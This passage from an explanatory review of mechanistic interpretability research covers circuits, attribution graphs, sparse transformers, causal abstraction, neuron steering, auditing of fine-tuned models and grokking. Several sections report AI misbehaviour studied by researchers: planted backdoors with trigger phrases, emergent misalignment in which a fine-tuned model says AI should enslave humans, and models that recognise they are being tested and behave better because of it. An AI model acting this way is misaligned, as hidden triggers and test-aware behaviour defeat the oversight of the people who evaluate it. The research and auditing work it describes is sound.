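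The rest of the improvement came from relevance patching (RelP), a form of attribution that treats the network's nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers. For example, at a gate reading of 2, Swish(2) = 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. RelP holds the 0.88 constant, so the reading receives a credit of 1.76, exactly the amount it produced. Using the true slope of 1.09 would give a credit of 2.18. Because the credit RelP assigns never exceeds the amount produced, the scores still add up after many layers.

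A circuit consists of connections as well as neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed on the order of 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram. They accept that even a reasonably complete list of neurons is too long for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers will have to group the neurons.

#### From Dallas to Austin

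Their second task came from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, could come from two steps of reasoning (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin) or from a memorised association between the two cities.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed on a smaller model with 18 layers. Each graph links the learned features, rather than the neurons, that contributed to one answer on one prompt. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's MLPs with 30 million features, each active on few inputs. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the real model without explaining them, and add "error nodes" for what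 the features don't reproduce. They then remove the minor connections and group similar features by hand.

In the graph for Dallas, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". A direct shortcut also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin". Since the graph describes the replacement model and not Claude itself, the researchers checked it in Claude. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

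The team says that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures a small fraction of what the model does. They chose their examples from these successes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes an artificial network with a known circuit, in which the transcoder could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same outputs. This error hides intermediate steps, so it casts more doubt on shortcuts in a graph than on a step like "Texas" that the swap has confirmed.

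Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons instead of learned features. Their circuit for this prompt contained 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in a different model. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state's name.

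### Networks trained to have few connections

Ordinary circuits are hard to read partly because almost every neuron connects to every other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks without this problem. They trained the networks on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The units of a circuit in these networks are individual neurons, channels inside attention heads, and entries that a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each connection between units is one nonzero weight.

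Gao and colleagues tested 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that still performed well with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 units and 9 connections:

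- In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
- The sign of the copied signal decides which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The circuit should therefore fail on long lists, and the full model did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is unusually good evidence for a circuit, because the researchers could use the circuit to predict a mistake outside the examples they had used to find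 it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the method to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse training to produce competitive models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model changed the ordinary model's prediction in the right direction, though they consider these results preliminary.

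#### When pruning invents a circuit

A circuit can pass the sufficiency test without being the one the network uses. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then applied the pruning algorithm to a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had never learned this task, but the algorithm still found a set of about 30 units that performed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 units.

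This is possible because a large network contains an enormous number of subsets of units, and switching off the right units can leave errors that happen to cancel out. Pruning also changed what some units responded to. For example, one responded to male names in the full model and to female names after pruning.

In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs found a circuit that performed well on these examples. When both people had the same gender, the full model still assigned an average probability of 81% to the right answer. Many of the circuits failed completely in those cases, which showed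 that they had not captured the model's mechanism.

These results count against the pruning algorithm rather than against sparse training. The replication also used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but its author now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. A reader of the post proposed a stricter test, which switches off random or deliberately unfavourable selections of the units outside the circuit, so that a circuit can't pass because of one lucky combination of errors. Shilov and colleagues' method carries less of this risk because it groups neurons by how often they occur together instead of searching for the subset with the best output.

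### Testing an algorithm by swapping states

Ablation can show that a group of neurons matters, but an explanation should also identify what the group computes. Researchers often express that computation as a simple algorithm and test whether the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction if changing one of its variables has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

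The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher believes it first computes x + y and then adds z.

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the state that supposedly holds x + y, which should be 9.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), where x + y is 3 and the normal output is 6.
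3. During the second run, replace the state with the saved one and let the network finish.

If the researcher is right, the network adds 9 to its own z, which is 3, and outputs 12. The table shows how the result depends on what the state actually holds. Its last column repeats the test with a different first input.

| What the copied state really holds | Output when copied from (4, 5, 6) | Output when copied from (4, 5, 10) |
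|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| None of the inputs | 6 | 6 |

If the account is correct, the output should be 12, but with (4, 5, 6) a state that held y + z would also give 12, because 1 + 11 = 12. The second input distinguishes between these two possibilities. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

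#### How Llama adds six months to August

A real network seldom keeps a variable in one convenient place. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that behaves like the variable. If the columns of a matrix R are these directions, perpendicular to each other and of length 1, the swap is

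h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

h_o is the stream's vector in the original run, and h_c is its vector in the run that supplies the new value. The formula replaces the part of h_o that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents the months as points on a circle, but the swaps showed that it does not find the answer by moving six steps around the circle. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could replace the starting month on its own. When they copied it from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model answered December, and such swaps worked more than 95% of the time. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate for swaps of the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer became reliable. The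 MLP therefore seems to combine the starting month with the number of months to add.

To work out what month is six months after August, the eighth month, the model computes the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers copied the state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the state for the August question into an addition problem, it answered 14 or, oddly, 114. Over 60% of swaps in this second direction gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none produced a month. Even when the model got a question wrong, it had often added correctly. For "twenty months after October", it had reached 30 but failed to convert it into a month.

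Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers, so the 28 probably don't include every neuron involved.

The 28 neurons form clusters, each of which calculates the remainder when the sum is divided by a certain period: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. To add 18 and 4, for example, the period-10 neurons together represent an angle that stands for a last digit of 2. That leaves 2, 12, 22 and so on. The period-20 cluster narrows the possibilities to 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82, and only 22 also fits the period-50 cluster. The clusters with short periods help separate the answer from nearby numbers. When the researchers switched off the two neurons that track whether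 the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

The same mechanism handles weekdays, hours and plain addition of numbers up to 100. Shilov and colleagues' attribution scores provide a partial check by a different method. They place 17 of the 28 neurons among the top 40 in layer 18 for addition prompts. The evidence covers only one model and questions that involve adding, and the researchers have not worked out how later layers turn 14 into February. When they tried to set the sum directly, they had to amplify the signal tenfold, which suggests that the later layers may rely on more than these clusters.

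### Why several algorithms can pass the same test

An algorithm can pass every interchange test even if the network does not use it. For example, a network might hold x, y and z in three separate neurons and add all three in a single step at the output, without ever computing x + y. A search for x + y would still find a suitable direction, the one that raises the first two neurons equally. In the run on (1, 2, 3), raising x + y from 3 to 9 along this direction changes the neurons to (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as predicted. The direction that raises the last two neurons equally works just as well for y + z. Both (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) therefore pass the test on every pair of inputs, although the network follows neither order.

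Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of ambiguity in small networks trained on logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and several algorithms could fit it. Trying other swaps can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. In the three-number network, x can still be replaced alone, which would be impossible if the network had merged x and y. Feucht and colleagues have this kind of evidence. They could replace the starting month on its own before layer 18's MLP, but mostly could not afterwards.

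Sutter and colleagues (2025) objected more generally that almost any algorithm fits a network if the mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's states can be any function at all. Suppose a layer has a different activation vector for every input. A sufficiently complicated mapping could then identify the input from the vector and calculate x + y itself. To "set x + y to 9" in the run on (1, 2, 3), it could replace the layer's vector with the one for another input that totals 12, such as (9, 0, 3). The network would output 12, but the mapping would have calculated the sum that the researcher attributes to the network.

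Researchers usually respond by restricting the mapping. Distributed alignment search allows only a limited number of straight directions, at most 16 out of the stream's 4,096 dimensions in the study of months. Such a mapping can select and combine what is already in the stream, but it is too simple to store a table of inputs and answers. Researchers can also learn the mapping on some inputs and test it on others, or on a different task. The swaps between addition problems and months are a demanding test across tasks, because the researchers had learned the directions for each task separately and had not trained them to turn 14 into February.

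Restricting the search to straight directions assumes that the network stores the variable that way, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes. If the network uses a more complicated code, the search will fail even when the algorithm is correct. The restriction can also leave more than one answer, as in the three-number network, where the directions for x + y and y + z are both straight.

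## What neuron-level knowledge predicts about the whole model

If researchers understand what a model's neurons do, they should be able to predict how the model will behave in a new situation, or change its behaviour on purpose. These are harder tests of an explanation than whether a neuron's label sounds convincing. So far, researchers have had more success using neurons to change behaviour than to detect it, and the combined effect of several neurons often differs from the sum of their separate effects.

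### Neurons as detectors and as controls

Most tools for monitoring or steering a model must be trained first. A probe needs labelled examples, and a sparse autoencoder has to learn a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether the neurons of open models could be used instead, without extra training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons for each task, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, an automated description of it, and a "J-lens" readout, which lists the words that the neuron's output makes the model more likely to say.

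The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron that fires on discussions of poison, for example, might fire on a detective novel as well as on a request for instructions for making it. Labelled examples can teach a classifier to ignore the novel. Such a neuron is more useful when nobody has collected examples of the harm yet.

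Neurons did better at steering, where Shone and Dunlap found them about as effective as trained methods. They describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A researcher can bypass the gate by adding the neuron's output vector directly to the stream, so it no longer matters when the neuron would have fired.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrates the difference between when a neuron activates and how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that this neuron promotes the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output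 vector. Adding that vector to make the model say "John" would have the opposite effect.

Pushing a single neuron can change how a model describes itself. The *Neuron Persona Library* records an experiment on a model with 442,368 neurons, the same number as Qwen3-8B. The experimenters pushed each neuron up and then down, and each time asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Since pushes led to off-topic replies about as often as to new identities, many of these neurons may have disturbed the model's usual answer without storing a persona.

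*do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B that took about 20 hours, found that the effects of steering neurons level off as the push gets stronger. The slope of the effect at a neuron's normal activation is therefore a poor guide to what a large push will do.

### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Because it starts from the existing weights, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 keeps its place, and researchers can compare it directly with its earlier version. They can't match neurons by position in this way when comparing independently trained networks.

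Shone and Dunlap made this comparison in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others had gone through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to it. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that work from the weights. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the main phase of training on general text. If so, neuron descriptions made for the original model remain useful for the modified one.

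Narrowly fine-tuned models may be unusually easy to audit. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the differences revealed what the fine-tuning data was about, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. They suspect overfitting, since mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the effect. An auditing method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model could therefore fail on a commercial one, whose training data are much more varied.

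Trained tools can audit models too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. On a benchmark that required agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The tool also helped in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Training directly rewards only accurate reconstructions, so a fluent description can be wrong, and the researchers therefore confirmed their case studies with independent methods.

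Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning", meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They studied public models that developers had trained to forget cybersecurity material from the WMDP benchmark, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the methods whose effects generalised seemed to work like backdoors. A low benchmark score would not have revealed this, but knowledge of the neurons helped to predict that the facts might still be recoverable.

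### Why the effects of neurons don't add up

Adding up the results of many small experiments does not always predict the effect of a large change. In the earlier example of min(1, a + b), with a and b both at 1, removing either neuron alone has no effect, but removing both does. The table compares this example with two other arrangements. In the second, b = ReLU(1 − a), so b is a backup that stays at zero as long as a is working. In the third, a and b are again both 1, but the output requires both.

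| Neurons removed | Shared work: min(1, a + b) | Backup: a + b, with b = ReLU(1 − a) | Joint work: ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing both neurons always lowers the output by 1, but adding the separate losses gives 0 in the first two cases and 2 in the third. The outputs are also the same whether the neurons share the work or one is a backup, so a researcher has to measure b while removing a. If b was already at 1 and stays there, the neurons were redundant all along, but if it rises from 0 to 1, the network has repaired itself.

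Language models show both redundancy and active repair. The six neurons that help Llama choose a word after "an" are an example of redundancy, since any five of them are enough. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described active repair in *The Hydra Effect*. When they switched off an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts, a later attention layer often compensated. Some late MLP layers that normally reduced the probability of the model's preferred answer also reduced it less. The model had not been trained to cope with missing parts, so the repair must have come from the way it processes ordinary text.

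In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar effects on general text when they switched off single attention heads in several families of models. The repair was incomplete, and its size varied greatly between prompts. Part of it came from the rescaling before the final output, which could make up for as much as 30% of a head's direct effect.

This kind of repair needs no backup component. Suppose the final stream is a vector of length 10. Two heads each contribute 3 units in the direction of the right answer, and everything else contributes 8 units at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the answer's share is 6/10 = 0.6. If one of the heads is removed, the stream has 3 units in the answer's direction and a length of √(3² + 8²) = 8.54, so the share is 0.35. It would be 0.30 if the divisor were still 10. Rescaling restores about a sixth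 of the loss because the vector is shorter.

In the first part of their study, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was still readable even though it was spread across them. This could be due to redundancy, active repair or both.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

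Emergent misalignment is a change in behaviour that would be hard to predict from the training examples alone. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who named the phenomenon in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. On a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

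Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code also did not have it when the user had asked for the code for a security class. The code alone therefore did not explain the change, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, and the broader misalignment appeared mainly when the phrase was present. A tester who did not know the phrase could easily have missed the misalignment.

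In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each feature that had become more active to see how the model's behaviour changed. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned model less misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

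Fine-tuning seems to have made the model rely more on a character it had already learned from its training text. This would explain why the change was so broad, since a character who secretly sabotages code might also give cruel advice. Any fine-tuning may also weaken whatever normally suppresses such characters in a chat model, but this is probably not the main explanation, because fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the same broad change.

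The OpenAI researchers found the persona feature only after they had seen the misbehaviour, so it explained the behaviour but didn't predict it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) came closer to a prediction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They took the average difference between activations for misaligned and aligned answers in one fine-tuned model, then removed this direction from other versions of the same model trained on different harmful data. Misalignment fell sharply in those versions too. A measurement in one model therefore predicted the effect of an intervention in another, though both came from the same original weights.

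Shone and Dunlap included emergent misalignment among the behaviours they traced to individual neurons. Their conclusion that fine-tuning reuses existing functions fits the persona account well. But a persona direction can combine many neurons, and finding them does not show how much of the change each one causes. Researchers have to test the neurons together to determine that.

### A proposed workspace inside the model

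In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a structure that would extend across much of a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, starts from global workspace theory, which holds that most processing in the brain happens in specialised systems outside awareness, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many systems can use. People can report this information and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of planning where to go shopping, as opposed to adjusting one's posture.

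Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a residual-stream vector into words that the model is inclined to say. They built it as follows:

1. For a position t in a prompt, they calculated how a small change to the stream in layer ℓ would affect the final layer's stream, both at that position and at every later one. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
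2. They averaged the tables over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer, J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ is t or any later position.
3. To read a vector h_ℓ, they multiplied it by this matrix and applied the model's usual final steps, softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). W_U is the matrix that turns a stream vector into scores for tokens.

Averaging over contexts separates a general tendency to mention something from an effect that occurs in only one situation. A direction that raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in every context has an average effect of 0.4. A direction that raises the score by 4 in one context out of a hundred, and has no effect in the others, has an average effect of only 0.04.

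The lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction. A vocabulary has far more tokens than a stream has dimensions, so many combinations of these directions can produce the same vector, as with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of vectors that a small number of the directions can produce with positive strengths. They call the limit on this number somewhat arbitrary, and they varied it in their analysis.

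When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with only the numbers. Inside the model, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress through the task. The readouts were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switched to the next word of the answer.

Reading such words doesn't prove that the model uses them, so the researchers also changed them. In some edits, they measured how strongly an activation pointed along two word directions and swapped the two values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. A value of 3 for one word and 0 for another would become 0 and 3. In other experiments, they suppressed the J-space. The model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex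 internal reasoning. Some damage was to be expected, since the lens selects directions for their influence on the output, so it is more informative that some abilities survived while others suffered.

In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and editing out these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on the model recognising that it is being tested. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick", although in that case the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

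The hypothesis also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say when interrupted should change how it behaves when it isn't. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted situations, which the training had not directly covered. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing those representations undid most of the improvement. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than a list of suggestive words, because the prediction could have failed.

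#### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that a language model reproduces the brain's workspace. A transformer has no obvious separate processors for different kinds of input, and information passes through its layers in one direction during each calculation, whereas loops are important in the theory. Information enters the brain's workspace through a sudden "ignition", and it is unclear whether the competition they observed in the model is similar. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, unless researchers extend it. It relies on the average effects of small changes, so it is least reliable where components interact strongly.

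The outside experts Anthropic asked to comment on its report included the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain model that inspired much of the work (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the comparison with neuroscience, but an independent replication would have to come from others.

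Even a perfect match in function would not settle whether a model has experiences. The Anthropic paper takes no position on this, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. How much of a model's reasoning passes through the J-space matters more for predicting its behaviour. Most of the model's representations lie outside the J-space, so a harmful calculation could perhaps take place without any revealing word appearing in the lens.

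### Harmless parts and harmful combinations

To predict a network's behaviour, one has to know how it combines its neurons as well as what each neuron responds to. Neel Nanda's example of neurons for pointed objects and socks, reported by Hindustan Times, is deliberately absurd, but the same problem arises in the exclusive-or network. If the output weight of h2 were −1 rather than −2, the output for two active inputs would be 2 − 1 = 1, and the network would compute ordinary "or", even though the descriptions of h1 and h2 would be exactly the same.

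Checking every combination of neurons separately is infeasible, because a model with 442,368 neurons has about 98 billion pairs and 14 quadrillion groups of three. Neurons can also have a large combined effect without interacting in any complicated way. If 1,000 neurons each raise the log-odds of a harmful answer by 0.005, each alone raises the odds by about half a percent, which could easily escape notice, but together they make the odds about 148 times as high.

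Cammarata replies, in a passage thezvi quotes, that explanations constrain each other like the answers in a crossword. If a neuron supposedly detects socks, the neurons that feed it should plausibly provide evidence for socks, and the neurons it feeds should compute something for which that information is useful. A wrong explanation will eventually conflict with the explanations of neighbouring neurons. He argues that understanding the whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. Researchers would first map the network and then examine the many smaller parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour, rather than search for a single "deception" neuron. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

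The network's structure partly supports his reply. A combination of neurons can affect behaviour only if later components, or the final output, respond to it. If pointed objects and socks together had a dangerous effect, some later part of the network would have to use both signals, and a complete map would include that part. Researchers could then trace the connections back from the outputs that worry them, without testing 98 billion pairs.

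However, the map would have to describe connections as well as neurons, and be accurate for combinations absent from the texts used to make it. For example, a neuron that responds only to pointed objects and socks together might look inactive in every sample. Several algorithms can also fit the same measurements of a network, whereas a crossword has a single intended solution. Agreement between neighbouring explanations makes each more believable, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing is missing. A better test would be to use such a map to predict a harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. In Shone and Dunlap's audits, researchers had put the hidden behaviours into the models.

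## How training builds new abilities out of small weight changes

Gradient descent changes each weight only slightly at every step, yet some abilities appear abruptly after a long period with no visible progress. Gradual changes in as few as two weights can produce this pattern.

### A plateau from two weights

Take the earlier two-weight model, now written y = a·b·x, and suppose the correct answer is s·x. Training then has to bring the product a·b to the target strength s. With a loss of (s − ab)²/2 and very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights at these speeds:

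da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is training time, the number of updates multiplied by the step size. As before, each weight changes in proportion to the other, so when both are small, both barely move. The product u = ab changes at a rate of (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, a² and b² are both u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow when u is near 0 and again when it is near s, and fastest halfway between. The solution is an S-shaped curve, where u0 is the starting value of u:

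u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u0)

The product u reaches half its target s at t = ln(s/u0 − 1)/(2s), where u0 is its starting value. If u0 = 0.001, t is about 3.45 for s = 1 and 6.21 for s = 0.5.

| Time | u when s = 1 | u when s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.224 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.428 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.489 |

At time 4, a network trained on both patterns has learned three quarters of the stronger one and a tenth of the weaker one. Someone who tested it only occasionally might conclude that it had acquired two separate abilities in two jumps, although it followed the same rule throughout.

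The plateau comes from multiplying two small weights. A network with a single weight, y = w·x, obeys dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, the weight gets halfway to its target at t = 0.69, whatever the value of s, and changes fastest at the start. In the two-weight network with s = 1, reducing the starting value of u from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the wait from 3.45 to 6.9. The climb from 10% to 90% of the target takes 2.2 units of time in both cases, so it looks more sudden after the longer wait.

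Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived these equations for networks without activation functions. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights suitably arranged, the network learns each pattern in the data along its own curve, with the strongest patterns first. Small random starting weights gave nearly the same curves in simulations. A network with tanh neurons did too, though the researchers warned that this was "likely to be problem dependent". *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) extends the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It also points to another source of plateaus, the symmetries that allow different weights to give the same network. Training can slow down near symmetric settings, for example while several neurons still have almost the same weights.

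### Delayed generalisation on modular addition

A network can also get every training example right long before it can answer new ones. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the most complete explanation of a case of grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 = 37.

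There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly, while its accuracy on the rest stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Nobody could have predicted this rise from the training accuracy, which had already been perfect for thousands of passes.

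#### The algorithm

The finished network adds numbers by rotation. On a clock face with 113 hours, moving the hand 100 hours and then another 50 leaves it pointing at 37. The network represents the position of the hand by a cosine and a sine:

1. The embedding, the table that converts tokens to vectors, represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). The angle w is 2πk/113, where the whole number k, the frequency, determines how far one step turns the hand.
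2. Attention and the neurons combine the two inputs by the rule cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and by a similar rule for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 for the right answer and less for all others.

The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. A single frequency would hardly be enough, because the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.59.

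Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the activation. Replacing all 433 with their formulas increased the loss by only 3%.

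#### Why no single weight shows the algorithm

Suppose one entry of the embedding follows the wave for frequency 14. Its weights for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are then 1, 0.71, 0.01 and −0.69. No single weight indicates a rotation, and the wave appears only across the weights for many numbers. The entry isn't special either, because rotating the residual stream would spread the wave over other entries.

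The neurons are more informative than the weights, but no neuron performs the addition alone. In this network, 44 neurons work at frequency 14, and even their combined output barely distinguishes the right answer from the nearest wrong one. The embedding, the neurons and the output weights implement the algorithm together.

Researchers also have to choose the right way to analyse the weights. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network can multiply modulo a prime by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so each nonzero number has an exponent. The exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and the fifth power of 3 is 5, the same as 2 × 6 modulo 7. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, the weights again showed a few clean frequencies. Earlier analyses had used waves suited to addition, which made such networks seem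 to use every frequency at once.

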